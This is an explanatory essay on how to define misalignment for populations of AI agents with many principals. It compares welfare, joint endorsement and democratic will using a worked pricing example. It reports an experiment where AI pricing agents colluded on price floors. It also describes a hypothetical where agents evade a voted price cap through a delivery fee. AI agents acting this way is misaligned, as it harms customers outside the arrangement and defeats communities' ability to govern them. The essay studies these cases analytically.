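# What it means for a collective of AI systems to be misaligned when no one holds its goals

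## What does it mean to call an AI system misaligned, and what changes with many systems?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act in line with what a person, organisation or society wants or values. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from that standard. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in research on the dangers of highly advanced future systems. Academics and companies then applied it to much else, including the everyday work of making chatbots helpful and truthful (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*).

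Most research on misalignment is about one AI system directed by one person or company. But AI systems increasingly act in shared markets and software projects, each on behalf of someone different, and together they can produce results that none of those people asked for. An observer may want to call the whole population misaligned, much as a single system can be. However, the population may have no goal-holder, meaning a person, body or system whose own goals explain what the population does. It is then unclear what two things the observer is comparing.

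### One assistant and one user

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant "buy me new shoes". The example comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an account of how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own) behave in groups. The request carries unstated conditions about size, budget and timing, and an agent may pursue the literal wording at their expense. Say the assistant orders a pair two sizes too small, and a critic calls it misaligned. The critic is making a comparison with three parts:

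- a *bearer*, the thing that the critic calls misaligned (here the assistant)
- an *alignment target*, the thing with which the critic compares it (here what the user meant)
- a *rule for how much deviation counts*, since a pair that costs slightly more than the user had hoped may not deserve the word.

Jha and colleagues treat alignment as a relation between two things and ask what each one is. A rule about deviation then determines whether the relation counts as misalignment.

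Even with a single assistant, it can be unclear which thing is being called misaligned. "The assistant" could mean the language model or the whole product, including the shopping tools a company has attached to it. If one of those tools lists the sizes wrongly, the model may have done everything right while the product bought shoes that don't fit. Researchers disagree over the same choice. According to Jha and colleagues, some want a model's measurable behaviour to match its developer's intentions. Others look at deployed systems together with the social relations around them, and judge those by an outside moral standard. Still others worry about the goals of future systems that could escape human control. These aims can conflict. Work that stops a model from making things up helps it meet its developer's intentions, but someone who fears a takeover may object that it makes the model more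 competent without making it safer.

The target of alignment can be defined in even more ways. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and split preferences into those people reveal by their behaviour and those they would have if they were better informed. The right-hand column below applies his definitions to the shoes.

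| Alignment target | What the agent does | The shoe request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Buys any new pair |
| Expressed intentions | What the user intends it to do | Buys a pair that fits, at a price the user can pay |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Buys the narrow heels that the user always buys |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Buys what the user would pick on learning that the heels cause injury |
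| Interests or well-being | What is best for the user, objectively speaking | Buys sturdy flat shoes, even if the user would never choose them |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Refuses a pair made with forced labour |

Gabriel moves down the list because each target would permit something he thinks an AI system should not do. Literal obedience turned everything King Midas touched to gold, and it led one game-playing agent to steer a boat in circles for points without ever finishing the race. Intentions can rest on false beliefs or aim at harm. Behaviour reflects addiction as well as choice, and people who have had few opportunities learn to want little. Full information corrects mistaken preferences but not malicious ones. A person's interests don't determine what they are entitled to, since stealing may well be in their interest. Values can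 take all of this into account, but someone then has to decide whose values count and who has the right to choose them.

The heels in the table match the user's revealed preferences but go against the user's interests. So a claim that the assistant is misaligned is incomplete until the speaker says what it should be aligned with. This is true even with one user and one machine, the case Gabriel's list mainly addresses.

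The rule for deviation gets the least attention, and it varies widely. One definition that Jha and colleagues extract from the literature makes a system misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent possible outputs in any respect. By that rule, nearly every system in use is misaligned to some extent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets a far higher threshold for "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop. It counts such a system as misaligned if humanity would not survive it, and adds that a different threshold might make sense in work less focused on extinction. Both rules suit their purposes, but the difference between them shows how little the word "misaligned" alone conveys about severity.

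### Many systems and many people

Critch and Krueger sort cases by the number of people who delegate a task and the number of AI systems that receive it, from "single/single" up to "multi/multi". They expect the single/single case, like that of the user with the shoes, to be temporary, because once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, and its creators or their rivals will have reason to make copies.

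When more people are involved, there are more principals, meaning people or organisations on whose behalf an AI system acts. The term comes from economics, where a principal is whoever delegates a decision. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) draws on that field to warn that an agent with exactly the same incentives as its principal can still act against the principal's wishes because one of them lacks information.

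One assistant can already have several principals. Anthropic lists three for its assistant Claude, namely itself, the businesses that build products on the model, and the end users. A single developer can write down how the assistant should handle them, but no one is in that position for agents that belong to independent principals. According to *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating such agents, a single principal can settle any dispute among its agents by decree, but nobody has the standing to decide when there are several independent principals. So no one can settle what the group should have done, as the user could for the assistant's purchase, at least on the simpler targets.

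An affected party is someone who bears the effects of an AI system's actions without being its principal. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's regardless of the effects on others, from social alignment, in which its goals fit those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, similarly argue that an assistant must answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society. When an assistant chooses the wrong pair of shoes, it mostly hurts the person who asked for them, but many agents acting at once can do most of their damage to people whom none of them serves.

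*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both principals and affected parties matter. After an earthquake, AI agents for a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a commercial logistics firm must work together to deliver medical aid. All four principals want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organisation wants it to go where need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the firm wants to keep costs down and honour its contracts. The injured, who have no agent in the negotiation, want treatment. If the aid arrives but most of it goes to one country, the group has met its members' shared objective, and whether it has succeeded in any other respect depends on which party's goals are used to judge it.

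With many systems, it is also less obvious what is being called misaligned. Critch and Krueger let the term "AI system" cover any collection of automated decision-making units, cooperating or not, so a whole population can be judged misaligned. They leave open when to treat it as many systems and when as one. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that this choice matters because alignment at one level does not carry over to the next, and he collects experiments in which groups of agents do worse than their members would suggest. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned when it followed its own default opinion, and found that conformity could push a population towards the opposite opinion. Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles, and found that organisations of several agents met business goals more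 effectively than individual systems but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows the individual agents to have been perfectly aligned beforehand. The two teams also measured alignment against different targets, so "misaligned collective" means something different in each study.

As for how much deviation counts, Critch and Krueger asked their threshold question only after expressly setting aside the difficulty of defining alignment with "a multi-stakeholder system such as humanity". That difficulty is the one at issue here, and their answer does not reach it. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, take up the question and reply with a scale instead of a line. They score a population, on a given issue, by the probability that two members picked at random hold incompatible goals. For goals that exclude one another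 entirely, the score is the share of all pairs whose members disagree:

$$\frac{\sum_{g<g'} 2\,n_g\,n_{g'}}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the size of the population and $n_g$ the number of members who hold goal $g$. Ten members split five against five contain 45 pairs, 25 of which disagree, so the score is about 0.56. A split of nine against one gives 0.2. The members can be people, AI systems or both, and the same population can score high on one issue and low on another. This captures something real about divided groups. But it measures disagreement among the members, and it depends only on the goals that they hold, so the score would be the same whatever the population went on to do. Someone who thinks that a population has behaved badly needs a comparison between its conduct and a target, and the score does not supply one.

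Some researchers would not call such cases misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's strategy, groups dangers by the kind of remedy they need. It classes most harms from failures of multi/multi alignment as "structural risks" rather than misalignment, because structural risks often need a response tailored to each case. This seems a sensible way to divide a safety team's work, but it does not show that a population cannot be misaligned, since two problems can be failures of the same kind and still need different remedies.

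### Agents that set prices

An experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 research illustrates the difficulty. It used a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same good set their prices and customers buy from the cheapest. In the textbook version, competition drives the price down to the sellers' cost. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in such games, gave them all the same wholesale price, and had each maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately. In round 1 one agent observed that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors, below which none of them would sell. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

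The evidence is stronger for the first version than for the second. Sellers in textbook competition also charge identical prices, because they all charge cost, so it matters a great deal how far above cost the matched prices were. Anthropic does not report this, the models that played the game, or the number of runs. It also expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, since they will have different contexts and often different underlying models. The experiment does show that agents pursuing only their own profit can quickly agree to keep prices up, but not how often they would do so in a real market.

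The following case is invented. It takes its structure from Anthropic's experiment and adds the numbers needed to compare definitions.

Three sellers offer the same good, and each has an AI agent that sets its price. A unit costs each seller 10. Twenty customers want one unit each. They value it at 10.5, 11.5, and so on up to 29.5, and each buys if the price is no higher than that value. At first all three agents charge 10, so all twenty customers buy and the sellers make no profit. Later all three agents charge 20. The ten customers who value the good at 20.5 or more still buy it, and the other ten go without.

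Each seller asked its agent for as much profit as possible, and every agent serves its seller faithfully, without deceiving it, ignoring an instruction or slacking. None of the sellers asked for a price of 20 or told its agent to work with the others. The sellers are the principals, and the customers are affected parties for whom no agent in the market acts. The case leaves open whether the agents reached 20 by exchanging messages or by watching one another's listings.

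Someone could call this market misaligned even though each agent has done what its seller wanted, but they would have to say what it is misaligned with. The target might be the welfare of everyone in the market, what sellers and customers would jointly accept, what a democratic community has decided about prices, or people's continued ability to push the price back down. It is also unclear whether the word requires a collective agent, meaning a group that acts on beliefs and goals of its own, or whether a pattern in the behaviour of three separate agents is enough. If the term applies to the market as a whole, someone has to say whether the market includes only the agents or also the sellers, the customers and the competition authority. An investigator would also need evidence besides the price, because, as Großmann argues, a harmful outcome cannot on its own establish that a system was misaligned.

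## Could a population of AI systems be misaligned with human welfare?

Welfare is the easiest of these targets to apply when no one holds a population's goals, because an observer can compare the state people are in with one they could have been in, whether or not any human or machine intended either. On this definition, a population of AI systems is misaligned to the degree that it leaves people worse off than an attainable alternative would. The definition applies to the population as a whole, and its target is aggregate welfare, which combines the welfare of individual people into one measure by a stated rule.

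Economists call such a rule a social welfare function and usually write it as $W$. A common form is a weighted sum:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, a number for how well off they are, and $w_i$ is the weight on that utility. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) uses a social welfare function, which need not be a sum, to judge the policies of a single AI system. The same function works for any number of agents, since only people's utilities go into it.

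In the pricing case, let each person's utility be their gain in money and give everyone a weight of 1. A customer's gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. At a price of 10, the twenty customers gain between 0.5 and 19.5 each, for a total of 200, and the sellers gain nothing. At 20, the ten customers who still buy gain a total of 50, and the sellers make 10 on each of ten units, or 100. $W$ therefore falls from 200 to 150. Customers lose 150, of which 100 goes to the sellers. The other 50 is what the ten customers who dropped out would have gained at the old price, which economists call a deadweight loss. *BLAST* (2026), which proposes a market where AI agents trade radio spectrum, also measures welfare as buyers' gains plus sellers' gains, and warns of deadweight loss when sellers fix their prices rigidly.

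### Adding up people's gains

This arithmetic takes for granted that people's gains can be added together at all. The best-known argument for adding them comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem rests on three assumptions about gambles:

- What is good for each person obeys expected utility theory, under which the value of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
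- What is good overall obeys the same theory.
- A gamble that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Philosophers call this the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

It follows that overall good is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a derivation that needs hardly any mathematics. Simplified, it goes like this. Ann and Bob might each receive a gift. A shared coin toss gives both of them their gifts on heads and neither on tails. An either-or toss gives Ann alone her gift on heads and Bob alone his on tails. Ann has a one-in-two chance under both tosses, and so does Bob, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good overall. Expected utility theory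 then requires

$$\tfrac12 W(\text{both}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{neither}) = \tfrac12 W(\text{Ann only}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{Bob only}).$$

If we set $W(\text{neither})$ to zero, the value of both gifts equals the value of Ann's plus the value of Bob's. When only Ann's outcome varies, overall good has to follow her utility scale multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

A critic who thinks equality matters in itself may prefer the shared toss, because it always treats Ann and Bob alike and the either-or toss never does, though neither Ann nor Bob has a reason to prefer it. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists this concern for equality among the principled grounds for rejecting the Pareto principle for gambles. A defender of the principle can answer that it is odd to call one gamble worse than another when it is worse for no one.

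## Could AI systems be misaligned with what the people they act for would jointly endorse?

The welfare definition can be applied without asking people what they think of the result, but a rival definition depends on what they would accept. On this view, a population of AI systems is misaligned to the degree that it brings about outcomes its principals would not jointly accept, whether or not those outcomes are good for them. The standard is collective endorsement, meaning what a set of people would jointly accept under stated conditions of information and fairness. Like the welfare standard, it applies even when no one holds the collective's goals, because people can accept or reject a state of affairs that nobody planned.

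Customers might jointly endorse a market that doesn't maximize total gains, or reject one that does. Suppose every customer in the pricing case knew that a unit cost 10 but wanted to keep three local sellers in business, and even the ten who went without preferred a price of 20 to losing the shops. Everyone would endorse the market, although total gains in money would still be 150 instead of 200. Now suppose the agents charged 10 but secretly read customers' private messages to plan their stock. Total gains would be 200, but the customers might well reject the arrangement.

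### Actual, informed and hypothetical agreement

"Would accept" can mean several things, one of which is actual consent, the agreement people have given. The ten customers who paid 20 each agreed to a purchase, but nobody asked them about how the agents set prices, and nobody asked the other ten anything. The sellers told their agents to earn as much as possible, which covers a price of 20 only in a general way. Real agreements always leave gaps like these. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems will generally have to fill them by working out what the parties would have agreed to.

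People give informed consent when they accept something knowing the relevant facts. A customer who assumes that a product costs 19 to supply may pay 20 without complaint, then object on learning that it costs 10. But information does not give anyone more bargaining power, so a customer who knows the cost and has nowhere else to buy may still agree to pay 20.

Hypothetical agreement under fair conditions is meant to deal with that, because it covers what people would accept if nobody could press an advantage. But nobody ever observes such an agreement. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, so it cannot bind anyone as a promise does. Its defenders usually reply that it works as a test of reasons, because if people would refuse an arrangement once nobody could exploit anybody, someone probably lacks a good justification for it.

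### Three proposals

The most ambitious proposal relies on an extreme form of hypothetical agreement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition" is B, because he would have asked for B had he known. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to work out the volition of humankind, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He had one very powerful system in mind, but the target depends only on facts about people, so it could apply to any number of systems. A population of AI systems would then be judged by the joint volition of everyone alive.

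Extrapolating people's wishes can lead far from what anyone now thinks, so Yudkowsky tracked three quantities. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might give way to a strong, clear one held by 10%, so a simple majority would not always decide. He also thought preventing something should take less agreement than bringing about something specific. Later in the same essay he moved these rules out of the starting procedure, fearing that a need for compromise would block better rules. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was meant to fail visibly and safely. In the pricing case, the lower bar for prevention would make it easier to establish that people reject a price of 20 than to establish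 which price they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it far from clear how anyone would put this into practice. Yudkowsky himself warned against extrapolating a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and against believing a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. The same suspicion applies to a critic who calls a population of AI systems misaligned with wishes that nobody has yet had.

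Gabriel expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about values, so he looks for a fair way to choose principles rather than trying to extrapolate anyone's wishes. He argues that building AI on one moral doctrine would impose it on everyone else, even if the doctrine were true, because its believers could not prove it to the rest. One candidate for a fair method is an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and privacy. But the reviewers also found that the documents differed over what the principles meant, and that companies had written the largest share of them. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

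Another candidate is the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Suppose the twenty customers and three sellers of the pricing case each choose a price without knowing which of the 23 they will turn out to be. Someone who assumes they are equally likely to be any of them and wants the highest average gain will pick 10, where the average is 200/23, or about 8.7, over 20, where it is about 6.5. Harsanyi argued for equal weights in the same way, and maximizing the average gain here is the same as maximizing aggregate welfare. But the sellers gain nothing at 10, so someone who mainly fears ending up worst off will prefer a price just under 10.07, where the least eager customer and each of the sellers (if they share the sales equally) all gain about 0.43.

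*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position chose principles for AI that favour the worst-off more often than people who did, and more often endorsed those principles on reflection. The researchers attributed this to concern for fairness rather than attitudes to risk, which is evidence against treating a choice behind the veil as a mere gamble. But a difference in how often people choose such principles does not show that everyone would accept them.

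Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles fair processes produce. They think that alignment with human intentions and the popular aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless" both give too little guidance to systems that operate in many domains with many parties, and that both have the wrong kind of justification. On their account, a population of AI systems would answer to publicly justified principles instead of anyone's particular wishes. Someone still has to apply agreed principles, though. Sellers and customers might all accept "charge a fair price" and then disagree about whether 12 is fair. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence that in a substantial portion of the data people label to train AI, the stated principles conflict or give no preference.

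Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with norms suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in it, rather than aligning all AI with a single target. A self-driving car, for example, would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would avoid harmful language. They call the approach contractualist, after moral theories that derive standards of conduct from agreement, and they lean towards standards that no stakeholder could reasonably reject. They expect such norms to be easier to follow than humanity's combined preferences, since a system has only a limited set of constraints to learn. The approach also doesn't depend on any developer being impartially benevolent.

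These researchers had many systems in mind from the outset, so their proposal fits a population most naturally. But norms for single roles can miss what the systems do together. Three agents could each follow the norm "earn what you can for your seller, without deceiving anyone or messaging rivals" and still arrive at 20 by watching one another's listings. A population would also need some norm about joint effects, and it isn't obvious whose role that norm would belong to.

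What parties will agree to for mutual benefit also depends on where they start. If the price is 10 and the sellers propose 20, they would gain 100 and the customers would lose 150. The sellers' gain is too small to compensate the customers, so the customers refuse. If the price is already 20 and the customers propose 10, they would gain 150 and the sellers would lose 100. Both sides then benefit if the customers pay the sellers between 100 and 150 to accept the change. The price ends at 10 in both cases, but in the second the customers have paid the sellers for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that benefit to everyone may be enough if the original bargaining position was fair, and they leave open what would make it fair.

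### When the principals have no joint preference

People may not have a joint preference to discover. Leave the customers aside for a moment and suppose that the three sellers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, all endorse the price of 20. They still have to divide the ten sales among themselves, and they consider three divisions:

| Division | Ada's sales | Ben's sales | Cleo's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 3 | 2 |
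| Q | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Each seller wants as many sales as possible, so Ben and Cleo prefer Q to P, Ada and Cleo prefer R to Q, and Ada and Ben prefer P to R. Whichever division the agents choose, two of the three principals would prefer another. If joint endorsement means that no majority wants to switch, then every division is misaligned, and the term can't distinguish one division from another.

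Replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule does not remove the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one collective ranking. The collective ranking has to cover every pair of options and be consistent, so that if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. He set four conditions:

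- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y, and not on how they rank any third option.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. The full proof is longer, but a short argument covers rules that also treat all people alike and all options alike. In the sellers' case, every pair of options splits them two against one. By the third condition, the rule's ranking of a pair can depend only on that split, so it must follow the two every time, follow the one every time, or declare a tie every time. Following the two puts R above Q, Q above P and P above R, which is inconsistent, and following the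 one gives the same circle in reverse. Always declaring a tie fails in another case, where two people rank x above y above z and a third ranks z above x above y. Everyone puts x above y, so the collective ranking must too. But x against z and y against z are both two-to-one splits, so the rule ties z with both x and y, which would make x and y equal.

One way out is to drop the first condition and rely on people's preferences having a convenient shape. Prices lie on a line. If each person has a favourite point on it and likes other points less the further they are from it on either side, majority voting has a stable winner. Suppose the choice is between 10, 15 and 20. Every customer most wants 10, while the sellers would jointly earn 0, 75 and 100, so they most want 20. A vote among all 23 people settles on 10, a vote among the sellers alone settles on 20, and neither vote goes in a circle.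 But the definition then works only where preferences have this shape. In the same market it would give an answer about the price but not about how to divide the sales.

Arrow's rules also use only the order of people's preferences. If gains are comparable between people, a rule can add them up, and P, Q and R tie at 100 each. Some comparisons look easy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare one person's inconvenience from wearing a mask with another person's severe illness. But they add that any such comparison needs its own moral justification, which utility theory can't supply. An observer who adds up gains has also gone back to aggregate welfare, so the result no longer depends on what people would accept.

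The remaining option is for people who cannot agree on a result to agree on how to choose one. Ada, Ben and Cleo could draw lots between the three divisions. Similarly, Gabriel describes a "democratic" approach that reaches principles for AI through voting, discussion and civic engagement instead of continually adding up individual views. But people who endorse a procedure may dislike its result, so a population could count as aligned while most of its principals wanted something else. People may also disagree about the procedure. Großmann finds Gabriel and Keeling's proposal more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Communities often deal with such disagreement by making some procedures binding on dissenters too, and the resulting decisions are a separate target for alignment.

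Arrow's theorem matters less for misalignment than it may seem, because a critic does not need a full ranking of everything a population might do, only to know whether people would accept what it did. If each seller would accept any division that gives them at least two sales, then P, Q and R all pass and no circle arises. This is an advantage of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach over finding the collectively best outcome, and they expect agreement on norms to be far easier than agreement on a scale for ranking all consequences. However, the test cannot distinguish between results that everyone accepts, and one person who demands six sales can make all three divisions fail.

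### Whose endorsement counts?

At a price of 20, each of the three sellers earns about 33 instead of nothing, so they all endorse it, but all twenty customers are worse off and do not. The market is therefore aligned if only principals count, and misaligned if affected parties count too. These two verdicts match direct and social alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*, and both are coherent. But if only principals count, any cartel whose members were happy with it would count as aligned, so the narrow reading is a poor guide when an arrangement harms people outside it.

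Most writers who base alignment on agreement choose the wider reading. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which applies voting theory to AI development, uses "stakeholders" for everyone affected, often including the public at large. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes that AI should be accountable to the people its decisions affect, much as public health officials are. On this account, people have reason to accept an official's decisions when democratic bodies indirectly oversee them and the official can give a justification that others can contest. The customers in the pricing case have received no justification for the price of 20 and have nowhere to contest it.

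Yudkowsky argues for including everyone in a way that even a selfish person might accept. He invites people to advise him on whose wishes should count, but deletes each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. A seller could not then recommend "count me". They could recommend "count whoever deploys the agents", but that rule would exclude them from every market where they are a customer. Yudkowsky would start with all the people alive today, who could later decide whether to include chimpanzees. Gabriel raises the same question about animals and people not yet born. Neither group can endorse anything, so if alignment is defined by endorsement, they count only through a representative or through other people's concern for them.

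Once the customers are included, we still have to decide how to weigh them. A head count favors them twenty to three. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which objections belong to individuals and small losses to many people do not add up. Going from 10 to 20 costs no customer more than 10, while going back costs each seller about 33. If only the size of the loss mattered, the sellers would have the strongest objection and the price of 20 would stand. A contractualist can reply that a reasonable objection takes more than a large loss, and that nobody is entitled to a profit that exists only because rivals have stopped competing. The reply seems right, but it depends on a view about what people are entitled to, which the appeal to agreement was supposed to make unnecessary. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that each group's weight should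 be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council advised by experts, but someone would still have to decide who sits on the council.

### When AI systems change what people endorse

So far the people judging the market have formed their views independently of it. Suppose instead that the agents hold the price at 20 for ten years. Older customers forget that the good once cost 10, younger ones never knew, and in a survey most of them call 20 fair. The market now matches what people endorse, but they endorse it because the agents kept the price there.

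Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it. For example, widespread contact with AI systems may gradually make people more accepting of AI that acts on its own. He offers this as a possibility and does not measure the size of any effect.

Telling people the facts solves part of the problem. If the customers accept 20 only because they are mistaken about the cost, they will object once they learn the true figure. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences also change through drift, through deliberate choice, and through adaptation to what is available. A customer who has grown used to steady prices may come to prefer them to low ones without being any better or worse informed. A system that serves whatever people currently prefer may also shift those preferences in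 undesirable ways. Preventing this requires separating legitimate from illegitimate influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Carroll and others for the view that it is not obvious how to do so. Anyone who combines a person's past, present and future preferences must also decide how much weight to give each.

Fixing the target in advance may seem safer. Großmann recommends this for alignment generally, by analogy with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Otherwise, he argues, a critic can call almost any harmful result "unintended" after the fact. In the pricing case, an investigator would record, before the agents start trading, which prices the customers accept.

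The objection is that people can be wrong when their views are recorded. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would have been glad that slavery was gone, but he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Gabriel also requires that people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice, which nobody can check beforehand.

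A workable compromise would be to decide in advance whom to ask and what to tell them, require that the AI systems being judged have not shaped their views, and leave open what they endorse. In the pricing case, an investigator might go to a town where sellers still compete, explain that a unit costs the seller 10, and ask what people think of paying 20. This would stop working if AI agents came to set prices everywhere, because they would then have influenced everyone's idea of a fair price.

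## Could a population of AI systems be misaligned with democratic will?

People who disagree about a decision often accept it because their community voted on it. On a third definition, a population of AI systems is misaligned to the degree that it goes against democratic will, meaning what a political community decides, or would decide, by procedures that give its members equal standing. A population can be misaligned in this sense without having goals of its own, as long as it has effects that a community could vote on.

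Unlike endorsement, a democratic decision binds people who reject it, even when it is unwise. Suppose the customers and sellers of the pricing case form a town, which votes 20 to 3 to cap the price at 9. A unit costs 10, so sellers who obeyed would lose 1 on every sale and soon stop selling. The agents get around the cap by adding a compulsory delivery fee of 1. All twenty customers then pay 10, and total gains are 200, the most this market can produce. The agents are aligned with welfare but misaligned with the town's decision. The definition should still count this as misalignment, because if AI systems may override a vote whenever they calculate that the voters have made a mistake, the vote decides nothing, and the town never gets to discover the mistake and repeal the cap.

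Most communities have decided very little about what AI systems do. Many legislatures forbid sellers to agree on prices, so agents that agreed on a price of 20 by exchanging messages would violate a democratic decision. The same laws generally let sellers match their rivals' listings without any agreement. If the agents reached 20 that way, a critic who called them misaligned with democratic will would have to claim that the town would vote against that price if asked, which assumes that a people has a will before it votes.

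### Does a people have a will?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought so. In *The Social Contract* (1762) he distinguished the general will, which aims at the common good, from the mere sum of private wishes. The political scientist William Riker replied in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that voting cannot reveal any such will. He had two main arguments, which Dowding (2006) sets out in *Can Populism Be Defended?*

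Riker argued, first, that reasonable voting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences. The following example uses numbers from Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003), a book-length reply to Riker. A town of 100 voters can leave pricing agents alone, cap the prices they set, or ban them. Forty voters prefer leaving them alone, then a cap, then a ban. Thirty-five prefer a ban, then a cap, then leaving them alone. Twenty-five prefer a cap, then a ban, then leaving them alone.

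| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each voter names one favourite | Leave alone, with 40 votes |
| Run-off | The two options with the most first choices meet in a second round | Ban, by 60 to 40 |
| Borda count | A first choice earns two points and a second choice one | Cap, with 125 points to 95 and 80 |
| Pairwise comparison | The winner must beat each rival one to one | Cap, by 60 to 40 and 65 to 35 |

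The voters' preferences are the same in every row. Riker concluded, partly from Arrow's theorem, that a voting result reflects the voting method as much as the voters' preferences.

He also argued that even if a community settles on one method, people can manipulate the result by voting insincerely or controlling which options appear, and that nobody can reliably tell an honest result from a manipulated one. Dowding adapts an example of Mackie's in which five members of a business school and four teetotal theologians choose one drink for a reception by the Borda count. With six drinks on the list, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25. Then an organiser who wants alcohol adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians rank them last. Beer now beats coffee by 61 to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The theologians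 can restore coffee's win by pretending that beer is the drink they like least.

Mackie largely disputes how often such things happen. He says that the Borda count and pairwise comparison pick the same winner in most practical circumstances, as they do in the table. He also re-examined the dozen or so historical cases in which Riker's school claimed that someone had manipulated an agenda, and argued that in each the manipulation did not happen or the evidence for it was very weak. A manipulator also has to know roughly what voters prefer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that votes reveal nothing about preferences. A blog post, *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, adds that later research has found political opinion to be roughly one-dimensional. When opinions line up in that way, as those in the table do, majority voting doesn't produce cycles.

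Dowding admires the historical work but doubts that it establishes a single popular will. He argues that insincere voting may be far more common than agenda control, since almost everyone chooses among the names on the ballot instead of the person they would most like to see in office. He adds that there are good reasons to prefer one voting method to another, but that none is obviously correct. This seems right, and it means that a critic who invokes democratic will should say which procedure they mean, preferably one the community adopted before it knew the result. The choice of procedure matters only when there are three or more options. Between prices of 10 and 20, every method in the table gives the same answer, by 20 to 3.

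Riker kept a more modest ideal, in which voters need only be able to remove officials who do badly. Mackie objected that officials have no reason to please voters if election results are arbitrary. Dowding answers that "arbitrary" does not mean random here, so good conduct can still improve an official's chances. A population of AI systems whose goals no one holds raises a different problem, because it has no official for voters to remove. The customers could vote out their mayor, but the agents would keep charging 20 unless the next mayor intervened.

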